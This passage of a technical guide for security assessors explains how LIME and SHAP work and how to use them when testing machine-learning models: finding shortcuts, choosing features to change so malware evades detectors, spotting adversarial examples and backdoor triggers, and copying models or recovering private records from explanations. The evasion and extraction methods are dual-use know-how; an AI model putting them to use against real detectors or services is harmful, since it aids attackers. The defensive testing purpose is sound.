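shap_explainer = shap.KernelExplainer(score, mean_row)
print(shap_explainer.expected_value, shap_explainer.shap_values(x))
```

Dividing by the standard deviation is necessary because LIME fits its surrogate to standardised columns. If column a has a standard deviation of 0.1, the package reports 0.2 for it rather than 2. Using the mean as the only background row is safe here because the model is linear. For a nonlinear model, the output at the average input can differ from the average output, so the assessor should pass many background rows.

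### KernelSHAP

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for every set of features. With 20 features, that is over a million sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every model.

KernelSHAP estimates the values with a weighted linear regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee show that the regression gives exact Shapley values if it covers every set, has no complexity penalty, and weights a set of s features by

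(M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)]

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With ten features, a set of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, while a set of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The smallest and largest sets count most because they show what one feature does almost alone or when almost everything else is present. LIME's weight, by contrast, keeps falling as more parts go missing.

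The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the model on both. For the spam message, the surrogate must output 0.5 with neither word and 0.9 with both, so the two coefficients must add up to 0.4. The best fit to the other two rows gives "free" a coefficient of 0.3 and "prize" a coefficient of 0.1, which are the Shapley values.

Like LIME, KernelSHAP needs only query access. It makes one prediction for each combination of sampled set and background row, so 1,000 sets and 100 rows take 100,000 predictions for one explanation. The marketplace limits each account to 500 uploads, so an outside attacker could not run this, and would need two accounts for a single LIME image explanation at the default settings. Neither method works well on a service that returns only the final label, because many altered copies produce the same label.

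### TreeSHAP's two modes

For tree models, SHAP has a much faster method that uses the structure of the trees directly. Lundberg and colleagues reduced the running time from O(TL2^M) to O(TLD²), where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree, M the number of features and D the greatest depth. For a model with 100 features and trees of depth 10, this replaces a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ with a factor of 100. The method explained a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds.

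TreeSHAP has two modes for handling absent features. In the path-dependent mode, it follows both branches of a split on an absent feature and weights each by the number of training records that took it. This needs no separate background data because the model already stores those counts. In the interventional mode, TreeSHAP takes the absent values from background rows. According to *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022), this perturbs features without regard to their joint distribution.

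The modes can disagree when features are related. Suppose a tree approves a loan, with an output of 1, only if the applicant has a high income and a job. It checks income first. Of 100 training records, 50 have a high income, and 45 of those have a job. Of the other 50, only 10 have a job. For an approved applicant:

| Mode | Base value | Income | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
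| Interventional | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Both rows add up to 1. In the path-dependent mode, knowing that the income is high raises the expected output to 0.9, because 90% of the high earners in the training data have a job, so the job can add little more. In the interventional mode, TreeSHAP combines the high income with the job status of all 100 records. Only 55 of those have a job, so the output rises to 0.55.

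For a security test, the interventional mode is usually closer to the threat model, because it shows how the model responds to values that an attacker can combine freely. For example, an attacker who forges a payslip can claim an income that would be unusual for the stated employment.

The current default for `feature_perturbation` is `"auto"`, which selects the interventional mode if the assessor supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. The interventional mode's running time rises in proportion to the number of background rows, and SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen rows.

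### Explainers for neural networks

DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer are faster than KernelSHAP on neural networks, but they need access to the network itself.

DeepExplainer builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation for the input with its activation for a reference input, then passes the differences back through the layers. Lundberg and Lee treat the nonlinear parts of the network as linear, so the result is approximate. DeepExplainer averages over a set of background inputs instead of using one reference.

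GradientExplainer uses expected gradients. It picks a background input and a random point on the line between that input and the one being explained, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by the difference between the two inputs. It then averages the results over many draws. On the three-feature model, the gradient is always (2, −1, 0.5), so the average is again 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Masked gradients can distort these attributions as well as cause PGD to fail, so the gradient checks for failed attacks are useful here too.

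The marketplace's network uses PyTorch, which affects the choice between DeepExplainer and GradientExplainer. SHAP's PyPI page describes DeepExplainer's PyTorch support as preliminary but lists PyTorch as a supported framework for GradientExplainer.

| Explainer | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Predictions, preferably probabilities | One prediction per altered copy |
| KernelExplainer | Predictions and background data | Sampled sets × background rows |
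| TreeExplainer, path-dependent | The trees and their training counts | Usually a fraction of a second |
| TreeExplainer, interventional | The trees and background data | Rises with the number of background rows |
| DeepExplainer | The network's layers and background data | Lower than GradientExplainer's |
| GradientExplainer | Gradients and background data | Many gradient calculations |
| LinearExplainer | The weights and background data | Almost none |

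An assessor can also use LIME or KernelExplainer with the estimator already in use for ART by passing a function that calls the estimator's `predict` method. If the assessor is using LIME to explain the marketplace's network, the function must also move the colour channels from the last dimension, where LIME's image explainer puts them, and convert the logits to probabilities.

### The state of both packages

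SHAP is under active development. In mid-October 2026, the latest release on PyPI was 0.54.1. Versions 0.50.0, 0.51.0 and 0.52.0 came out in November 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). The project was less settled in the past. According to SHAP's *Releases* page, version 0.42.0 added many changes from a fork that users had maintained separately, and the notes for 0.45.0 included an appeal for more maintainers.

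Several changes affect anyone who reruns an old script:

- Since 0.45.0, SHAP has returned the attributions for a model with several outputs as one array instead of a list with one array per class. In older versions, `shap_values[1]` meant class 1 for every input. It now means every class for the second input.
- Version 0.47.0 reworked the `feature_perturbation` setting. An older edition of SHAP's documentation gives the default as `"interventional"`, or path-dependent if there is no background data.
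- Version 0.47.1 corrected wrong attributions for tree models with missing data under newer versions of scikit-learn.
- Version 0.50.0 dropped Python 3.9 and 3.10, so a client with an older installation will have an older SHAP.
- Since 0.52.0, SHAP has logged a message when it uses only a sample of the background data. The message is at the "info" level, which Python hides by default.

The change in 0.45.0 is the most dangerous because code written for the old layout may still run and produce plausible numbers. The Iris example on SHAP's PyPI page appears to use the old layout. It selects `shap_values[0][0,:]` to get one flower's attributions for one species, but in the new layout this returns one measurement's attributions for all three species. Printing the array's shape first exposes the mistake.

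According to its release notes, the SHAP 0.53.0 release candidate no longer requires Numba, a compiler for Python code. This should make SHAP easier to install alongside other packages, such as ART.

In LIME's *Contributing* guide, the maintainer asks for a very good reason before anyone changes an external interface, to avoid breaking existing code. The fact that a script still runs therefore doesn't show that the installed copy of LIME is recent, so the assessor should compare its version number with the latest on PyPI.

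### What to record

Two people can explain the same output with the same package and get different numbers. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting its surrogates involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. KernelSHAP also samples when there are too many sets of features to try them all. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but not more accurate.

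The choice of output matters just as much. If the three-feature model's score is a logit, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.62, and the base value of −0.4 to a probability of 0.40. Explaining the probability instead of the logit changes the attributions for features a and b from 0.6 and 0.3 to about 0.15 and 0.07. A reader who doesn't know the scale could mistake the smaller numbers for a much weaker effect.

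| Record | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | LIME, NumPy and scikit-learn | SHAP, NumPy and the model's own library |
| Model and input | A hash of the model file, and the input as the model received it | The same |
| Output explained | Class, and whether the function returned probabilities | Class, and whether the values are probabilities, logits or raw scores |
| Reference data | Training data or its statistics; for images, the segmentation and `hide_color` | The background rows actually used |
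| Samples | Number of altered copies | Number of sampled sets |
| Method | Kernel width, distance, discretisation, feature selection and regression | Explainer, `feature_perturbation`, and how it hides features |
| Seed | `random_state`, and `random_seed` for images | Any seed set before sampling |
| Check on the result | R² and the surrogate's output for the input | Base value, and whether the attributions add up |

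The assessor should name a specific SHAP explainer in the code. According to SHAP's notes, the general `shap.Explainer` object chooses an explainer based on the model and the background data, so the same line of code can run a different algorithm on a different model.

Saving the background rows can create a privacy problem, since they are often real customer records. If the rows can't leave the client's systems, the assessor can store the row numbers and a hash of the file instead. The assessor can also use artificial background rows from the start and publish them in full, but then the base value describes those artificial records and not the client's customers.

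## What explanations contribute to a security test

An explanation gives an assessor a hypothesis about what a model's output depends on, which the assessor can test by changing the input. If SHAP attributes most of a photo's "toy" score to a yellow sticker, the assessor removes the sticker from that photo and adds it to photos of other things. The model relies on the sticker if the score falls when it is removed and rises when it is added, but without those changes the attribution alone is not a finding.

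Assessors can use LIME and SHAP explanations to look for shortcuts the model has learned, choose what to attack and spot tampered inputs. A service that gives explanations to outsiders needs a separate test, because attackers can learn from the explanations too.

### Finding shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that separates the classes in the training data but has little to do with the task. Suppose most of the marketplace's training photos of banned goods came from a police archive in which every item lies on a grey mat. The network may have learned to recognise the mat. It would then do well on test photos from the same archive but miss banned goods on a kitchen table.

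To look for shortcuts, the assessor generates explanations for several hundred correct predictions, because a shortcut produces right answers as long as the test data share it. The assessor then counts which features often rank near the top and considers whether each one should matter. If a background mat ranks first in 310 of 500 photos, the assessor replaces it with another background and also adds the mat to photos of toys. As a baseline, the assessor covers an equally large area elsewhere in each photo to measure how much any change of that size affects the network.

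Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, explained the predictions of four neural networks. They report that features unrelated to security strongly influenced all four. A detector of malicious PDF files relied heavily on two counts of JavaScript elements, the first of which was active for 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. This is a reasonable clue because malicious PDFs often use JavaScript, but the network also used the number of US-letter-sized boxes. A detector of Android malware treated touchscreen support, a launcher entry and internet permission as signs of a harmless app, although malicious apps often have all three.

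The examples from the fourth network support the model. It took the raw instructions of Android apps as input, and for one malware family it identified the code that intercepts text messages and phone calls.

This sketch tests whether a PDF detector depends on two suspect columns. It gives malicious files the values of randomly chosen harmless files in those columns, and repeats the swap with random pairs of columns for comparison:

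```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def caught(rows):                      # class 1 = malicious
    return np.mean(detector.predict(rows).argmax(axis=1) == 1)

def fall_after_swap(columns):
    changed = x_malicious.copy()
    donors = x_harmless[rng.integers(len(x_harmless), size=len(changed))]
    changed[:, columns] = donors[:, columns]
    return caught(x_malicious) - caught(changed)

n_columns = x_malicious.shape[1]
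controls = [
    fall_after_swap(rng.choice(n_columns, size=2, replace=False))
    for _ in range(200)
]
print("suspects:", fall_after_swap([17, 42]))
print("95% of random pairs stay below:", np.quantile(controls, 0.95))
```

If swapping the suspect features lowers detection by 40 points, and swapping nearly all random pairs lowers it by less than 3, the detector depends on the suspect features. The sketch swaps both JavaScript counts together because they carry almost the same information. Swapping only one might change nothing, since the detector could still use the other.

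### What counts as confirmation

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends using explanations to find shortcuts, and its case studies show how much different kinds of evidence can establish.

In one experiment, researchers trained a linear malware detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores. The address play.google.com became one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned which store an app came from. When the researchers trained and tested on malware from Google Play instead, the share of malicious apps detected fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because most of the apps were harmless. Some of the drop in detection could have another cause, such as Google Play malware being harder to recognise. A more direct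 test would be to add the address to malicious apps and run the original detector again. A malware writer could also add the address to try to avoid detection.

Warnecke's team had also examined VulDeePecker, a neural network for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Arp and colleagues noticed by hand that certain buffer sizes appeared almost only in safe code. A buffer of 32 characters occurred 116 times, 115 of them in safe snippets. Explanations then ranked number tokens and brackets among the most important parts of the input, and the researchers concluded that the network relied on artefacts of this kind. However, the system replaces every number with a generic token before the network processes the code, so 32 and 100 become the same input, and the explanations don't establish that the network uses buffer size as a shortcut. It may well use some other artefact, and a much smaller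 linear model did catch more vulnerabilities at the same false-positive rate (96.3% against 81.8%).

The strongest confirmation came from two systems that identify programmers by their coding style. Many of the 204 programmers in the dataset pasted their own template into every file, including code that the program never used. Arp and colleagues deleted the unused code from the test files, and both systems' accuracy fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original. The systems had therefore relied on the templates but mostly did not need them. The idea for this test came from comparing each programmer's files, without any explainer.

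A very simple model can also expose a shortcut. Arp and colleagues tested an elaborate neural detector on a recording of a botnet attack and compared it with a rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack packets and the neural detector caught 88.2%. The attack was so conspicuous that detecting it revealed little about either method.

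### How LIME and SHAP ranked

Warnecke and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with four other explanation methods. LEMNA, like LIME and KernelSHAP, needs only the model's predictions. The other three, which are gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), use the network's internals.

The main measure tracks the network's score for its original class as the features that a method ranked highest are removed one after another. The score falls quickly if the method found the features that mattered, so a smaller area under the curve of scores is better. Stability is the average overlap between the top features when the same input is explained several times, where 1 means identical lists. The table gives averages over the four networks.

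| Method | Area under the removal curve | Stability | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.279 | 4.8 |

SHAP did worst on both the removal test and stability. Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or LRP when the assessor has access to the network, and LIME when only predictions are available.

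This ranking applies to KernelSHAP on neural networks, some with thousands of inputs, and doesn't carry over to TreeSHAP on a random forest. LIME was also run with only 500 altered copies per explanation, a tenth of the package's default for tables, so more copies might have made it more stable. Unstable single explanations matter less in a search for shortcuts, because the assessor counts features over hundreds of inputs and much of the noise averages out.

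A more serious problem was that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA sometimes had no change in class to explain. They learn by switching features off, and switching features off in a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. Only 31% of the harmless Android apps had at least 5% of their altered copies change class, and below that level an explanation could be empty. This probably affects the mistakes that interest a security tester most, because malware that evades the detector is also classified as harmless. Explaining the logit instead of the label may help, since the logit can change even when the class doesn't.

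An assessor with only query access can explain a copy of the model instead. Warnecke and colleagues trained copies of two of the networks from their predictions and explained the copies with LRP. For the Android detector, about 70% of the top ten features matched those of the original; for the PDF detector, about 55% did. The assessor could create such a copy with an ART extraction attack, but should still test any resulting hypothesis on the original.

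### Choosing what to attack

Explanations can help an assessor choose which features to change in a table or a malware file, where every change has to leave the record valid or the program working. Warnecke's PDF detector offers candidates. The strongest signs of a harmless file, according to integrated gradients, included these:

| Feature | Active in harmless files | Active in malicious files |
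|---|---|---|
| Number of fonts | 98.4% | 20.8% |
| Number of digits in the title | 68.6% | 4.8% |

An attacker can add fonts and put digits in the title without touching the malicious code. Warnecke and colleagues instead suggest hiding the JavaScript or doing without it, but they did not test whether this works. To test either idea, the assessor would edit real malicious files, check that they still cause harm, and count how many the detector now misses.

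The assessor can start with the features that have the highest attributions but shouldn't rule out the rest. The easiest way to evade the spam filter in the first section was to change a feature with an attribution of zero. A fair test should therefore also include changing features chosen at random and features chosen by an ordinary attack, such as ART's Jacobian Saliency Map Attack. If changing the top five SHAP features evades the detector for 30% of files and changing five random features evades it for 28%, the explanations added almost nothing to the test.

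Explanations are also often an inefficient way to find changes that fool a model. When testers have access to gradients, PGD finds useful directions with much less computation. When they can only query the model, one LIME explanation of a table row takes 5,000 queries at the default setting, enough to try thousands of changes directly. Explanations are most useful for tree models, which have no usable gradients, and for changes that a person has to make by hand.

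Explanations can also guide attacks on training data, as the title of *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020) indicates. An assessor whose threat model includes poisoning should therefore assume that the attacker can explain the model too.

### Detecting adversarial examples from SHAP values

An adversarial example may look like a car to a person and be a cat to the network. If the network reaches "cat" for unusual reasons, its attributions might give the attack away. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, built a detector on this idea:

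1. They used ART and another library, Foolbox, to make adversarial examples with many attacks and settings, and kept those that reached the attacker's chosen class.
2. For each normal and altered image, they computed SHAP values for the neurons in the last layer before the output. With 64 neurons and ten classes, each CIFAR-10 image had 640 values.
3. They trained a small neural network to tell the two groups apart from these values.

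The detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on handwritten digits. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial example a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal image, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When Fidel and colleagues tested the detector on an attack they had left out of the training data, the AUC was almost the same, at 0.965 and 0.973, so the detector had learned more than how to recognize the particular attacks it was trained on.

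A detector with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms, as membership inference can when members are rare. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of 10,000 normal photos a day raises 500 false alarms.

Fidel and colleagues did not test the detector against an attacker who knew about it. They left adaptive attacks to future work, saying these are not trivial because the computation of SHAP values is not differentiable. This is probably a weak obstacle here, since only one linear layer lies between the neurons they explained and the logits. If SHAP explains the logits, the previous section's rule for linear models applies, and each attribution is a weight times the activation's difference from its background mean. An attacker can easily differentiate this formula. If SHAP explains probabilities instead, the formula is only approximate, but BPDA works with approximations of this kind.

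By the same formula, each of the 640 SHAP values for the logits is a rescaled activation, so they add no information to the 64 activations. Training the same detector on the activations would show whether the SHAP values help. The study lists published results for earlier detectors, including one that used activations, but those results come from different attacks and models.

An assessor testing such a detector should attack it and the classifier together, as described in the section on failed attacks. Until someone has done that, the 0.966 result applies only to attackers who don't know the detector exists.

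### Looking for a backdoor trigger

Explanations may also reveal a backdoor trigger if the assessor has some inputs that contain it. Suppose the assessor explains the classification of 200 photos that the marketplace's network classifies as toys, and in 12 of them the top-ranked patch is a yellow sticker in the corner. The sticker could be a trigger, or toy sellers might often use yellow stickers.

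To test whether the yellow sticker is a trigger, the assessor pastes it onto 100 correctly classified photos from categories other than toys, and a blue sticker of the same size onto copies of the same photos. If the network classifies 93 of the photos with the yellow sticker as toys, but only 2 of those with the blue one, it has a trigger, regardless of who put it there. If the counts are 4 and 2, the yellow sticker has little effect on its own, although it might still work combined with something else.

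An explanation cannot highlight a trigger that is missing from the input. If the assessor has only clean photos, the attributions for a backdoored model may look entirely normal. The training data, if the client can supply it, is a better place to look for the trigger.

### Recent studies in intrusion detection

Several recent studies attack and explain the same intrusion detector. What they can show depends on whether the attack changes the detector's decision.

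*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of explanations for intrusion detection on connected devices, reports that Munilla and Khammas evaluated SHAP and LIME with DeepFool. That attack pushes inputs across the decision boundary, so the explanations should change. For example, if the attack halves a flow's packet rate and the detector then classifies the flow as harmless, an accurate explanation must give the packet rate a different attribution. Such a change therefore doesn't show that the explainer is unreliable.

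*Beyond Detection Accuracy* examines small input changes that leave the prediction the same. If the top feature switches from packet rate to port number while the score stays at 0.93, either the model behaves differently at the changed input or the explainer is noisy. Running the explainer twice on the original input distinguishes the two. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) also studies robustness and explanation stability together, in cybersecurity classifiers. Neither property guarantees the other, since a model can have stable explanations and still be easy to fool.

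*Extending XReason* (2025) ran each explainer twice on the same records of network traffic. SHAP's results were identical every time, while LIME's always differed. SHAP's poor stability in Warnecke's tests came from KernelSHAP's random sampling, so the two studies may disagree about SHAP because they used different SHAP explainers. Repeatable explanations can also be wrong. Both tools' rankings agreed only weakly with those from a method that applies formal reasoning directly to the model, with average rank correlations of 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 is perfect agreement.

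*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) uses attributions to detect attacks on IoT intrusion detection systems, much as Fidel's team did for images. A detector of this kind needs to be tested with an adaptive attack. It may also have learned to spot impossible values, as in Alatawi's study. Running it on attacked flows that pass the validity checks from the section on evasion would show how well it detects attacks without that cue.

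### Copying a model through its explanations

A company may show customers why it rejected them, and an attacker can request the same explanations. An attacker can recover the previous section's three-feature model in four queries if the service returns only the score, or in two if it also returns SHAP values. The first query, (0.6, 0.2, 0.4), returns attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The second, with every feature raised by 0.1, returns 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05. Dividing the differences between the attributions by 0.1 gives the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and the attacker can then calculate the constant from either score.

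*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies services that return gradients. For a linear model, one gradient contains all the weights. The paper also proves that an attacker can recover a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. The gradient of such a network changes only where a hidden unit switches on or off. The attacker uses binary search along a line to find such a point, and the difference between the gradients on either side gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign. A few more queries determine the signs. For h hidden units, the attack needs on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of input features.

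For larger networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions:

| Target | Queries with gradients | Queries with predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer network, handwritten digits | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| The same design, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10,000 |

Gradients cut the number of queries needed to copy two deeper CIFAR-10 networks by a factor of about ten. The advantage nearly disappeared when one of those architectures was used to copy the other, so an attacker who guesses the wrong architecture may gain much less.

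LIME and SHAP values have also helped attackers, though less. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 attacks that use explanations, including one from an earlier study by Oksuz and others that used LIME or SHAP to choose its queries. The attack in that study needed 100 queries to copy a logistic regression trained on breast cancer data, but explanations of individual pixels did not help with images.

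Oksuz and colleagues recommend measuring how much explanations help an attacker by running the same attack with and without them, keeping the attacker's knowledge and number of queries fixed. ART's extraction attacks can provide the run without explanations, since they use only predictions. For the run with explanations, the assessor can train the same copy on the same queries and add a penalty when its explanations differ from the target's. If agreement with the target rises from 85% to 93% at 5,000 queries, the explanations have added 8 percentage points.

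### Learning about people from explanations

A leaked explanation can reveal the record it explains. Suppose an attacker has worked out the three-feature model's weights and background means, then obtains another customer's SHAP report with the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Dividing each value by the feature's weight and adding the feature's background mean gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, which is the customer's complete record. Real models are harder to invert, but *DeepLeak* (2026), a paper on protecting explanations, describes earlier attacks that reconstructed private inputs from Shapley values on leading commercial machine-learning services.

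Explanations can also reveal which records were in the training data. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested an attack that uses only the variance of a record's attributions across features. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so the model's output changes little near them and their attributions are small. The attack therefore classifies a record as training data if the variance is below a threshold. Half the records in these tests were training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

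| Data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Did gradients reveal members? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas hospital stays | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 photos | 93% | 53% | No |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 97% | 29% | No |
| Diabetic patients | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult census data | 85% | 85% | No |

The attack failed despite a large gap between training and test accuracy, because the variance differed too much from one photo to the next. Explanations added nothing when the attacker already knew the model's loss on each record, so they are most dangerous when a service hides its confidence scores but returns explanations.

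The attack using LIME explanations did no better than guessing, but the evidence is limited. LIME was so slow that Shokri and colleagues trained the models for this test on only 1,000 records and used only the shopping and hospital data. The gradient attack also failed on the shopping data at this size, so only the hospital data suggest that LIME leaks less than gradients do. They did not test SHAP. SHAP's GradientExplainer averages gradients much as integrated gradients does, and integrated gradients did leak, so an assessor shouldn't assume that GradientExplainer is safe.

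### Matching the defence to the leak

A defence that protects the training data can still leave the model open to copying. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, stopped the membership attack in the tests by Shokri and colleagues, but Milli and colleagues found that it made practically no difference to how quickly an attacker could copy a model. Differential privacy also protects training records, but Milli and colleagues doubted that it could prevent an attacker from reconstructing the model from explanations.

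Which defences work depends on how an attacker obtains explanations. Oksuz and colleagues point out that switching off the explanation service does not stop attackers who derive their own explanations from predictions or from a copied model. Query limits slow someone who uses the service directly but don't protect a report stolen from a customer's email, so the client should protect stored reports as carefully as the records they explain.

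The marketplace could also give sellers less detail, showing only the three features that counted most, without numbers. This would prevent the simple division used in the three-feature example. An attacker could still compare many such lists, so the assessor should repeat the extraction and membership tests with the reduced explanations before the client relies on them.

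## Where LIME and SHAP explanations mislead a tester

LIME and SHAP can mislead an assessor even when the software works correctly and nobody has tried to hide anything. A common mistake is to read an attribution as a measure of vulnerability. The three-feature model, 2a − b + 0.5c − 0.7, gives the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) a score of 0.5, and the earlier explanation used background means of (0.3, 0.5, 0.4). Suppose the assessor now uses a background with means of (0.6, 0.5, 0):

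| Feature | Attribution, old background | Attribution, new background | Change that flips the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0 | Lower by just over 0.25 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.3 | Raise by just over 0.5 |
| c | 0 | 0.2 | Lower by just over 1 |

The model and the input are the same in both cases. With the new background, feature a has an attribution of zero because its value equals the background mean, yet a smaller change to a flips the class than to any other single feature. An assessor who worked down the list of attributions would try b and c first. If c can't go below zero, changing c alone can't flip the class.

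Harmless files and other malware are both valid backgrounds for explaining a malicious file. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a Shapley explanation as an answer to why the model gave this output rather than the background's. A background of harmless files shows what sets the malicious file apart from them. A background of other malware shows what is unusual about the file among malware, and features that all malware shares get attributions near zero.

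The sign of an attribution can mislead too. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², whose average output is 0 when x follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the output is 2, so the attribution is +2. This output is the model's maximum, so any change to x lowers it, but a tester could take the positive sign to mean that raising x would raise the output.

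In another example from the paper, the model multiplies its features together. If the features are independent and average zero, SHAP gives each an equal share of the output. For the input (1, 10), the output is 10 and each feature gets 5. But adding 0.1 to the first feature raises the output by 1, while adding 0.1 to the second raises it by only 0.1.

### Noise from random sampling

Random sampling in LIME and KernelSHAP can change feature rankings between runs. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) treats this instability as part of LIME's design. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* describes a test in which LIME coloured the patches of an image differently from run to run, and the researchers who ran it proposed combining several runs into one picture.

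Suppose the true attributions of two features are 0.30 and 0.27, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.04. About 30% of runs would rank the two features in the wrong order. Averaging 16 runs cuts this to under 2%. A third feature with an attribution of 0.90 would rank first in almost every run, so the top feature can be reliable even when the order below it is mostly noise.

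Averaging removes only random error. If the replacement colour hides a yellow sticker in every run, it also hides the sticker in the average.

### Small changes to the input

Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure this with the ratio

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

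where g(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and x′ is the nearby input that makes the ratio largest. If a change of length 0.05 moves the attributions by 0.4, the ratio is 8. There is no ideal value, so the ratio is useful mainly for comparing methods.

LIME and SHAP explanations were fairly stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a small neural network. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to a handwritten digit, the network's confidence barely changed, but LIME's explanation changed a lot. Overall, methods that only query the model were less stable than methods that use its gradients.

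LIME's randomness can inflate the ratio. If two runs on the same input differ by 0.1, comparing inputs that are 0.01 apart can give a ratio of about 10 even if the model behaves identically at both. A second run on the unchanged input, as described in the previous section, shows how much of the ratio is noise.

A high ratio can also come from an accurate explanation. A random forest's output jumps wherever a tree splits, so two inputs on opposite sides of a split may need different explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this point and suggest that someone debugging a model may reasonably want an explanation to include unstable influences, while someone studying the underlying phenomenon would not. Security testing is closer to debugging, and an explanation that smoothed over a sudden change in the model's behaviour could hide a weakness.

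Other researchers have proved limits on this instability. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, guarantee a minimum level of stability for several explainers, including SHAP, that depends on how smooth the model is. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) introduces C-LIME, a variant of LIME for which the ratio never exceeds M/(2σ), where M is the model's largest gradient and σ is the spread of the altered copies. With M = 4, the limit is 4 when σ is 0.5 and 20 when σ is 0.1. Much of the stability therefore comes from averaging over a wider area, which makes the explanation less local.

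The most stable explainer may not be the most accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested LIME, SHAP and a third method on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough for the researchers to work out the right explanation. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three but gave the most accurate explanations.

### Correlated features and impossible inputs

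SHAP can also distort its attributions by creating impossible records when it fills in absent features. Suppose a network flow carries 1,000 bytes in 2 seconds, a rate of 500 bytes per second, and a background flow carries 80 bytes in 0.01 seconds, a rate of 8,000. When SHAP treats only the duration as absent, it queries the detector on a flow of 1,000 bytes in 0.01 seconds at 500 bytes per second. No such flow can exist, and the detector never trained on one, so the output used to calculate the attributions may be arbitrary.

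The assessor can avoid this problem by treating the three linked columns as one feature. SHAP then takes all three values from the same row, so they are always consistent.

Duplicate columns cause a different problem. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature can change the attributions of all the others. For example, a detector might output 1 only when two rare, independent signs, A and B, are both present. If SHAP uses the known features to estimate the rest, A and B each get about half the attribution. If the data has a second column, C, that always equals B, then A gets about two thirds, and B and C get about a sixth each. A now looks four times as important as B, even though the detector's output is the same for every real file.

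### Conditional or interventional

SHAP's two ways of handling absent features can give different answers, as in the TreeSHAP example of a loan applicant's income and job. Researchers disagree about which is right.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the interventional version, which fills in absent features from the background data regardless of the other features' values. Its example is a model that returns its first feature and ignores the second, on data in which the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the input (1, 1), the model returns 1, which is 0.5 above its average output, and this 0.5 is divided between the features. The conditional version gives each feature 0.25, because knowing the second feature reveals the first. The interventional version gives the first feature 0.5 and the second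 0. The interventional answer is the useful one here, because an attacker who changes only the second feature can't change the output.

Janzing and colleagues also tested the interventional and conditional versions of SHAP on linear models, where the interventional version had smaller errors. But they defined the correct attribution as the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which is what the interventional version computes for a linear model. The test measures how far the conditional version departs from that definition, but it doesn't show which definition is better.

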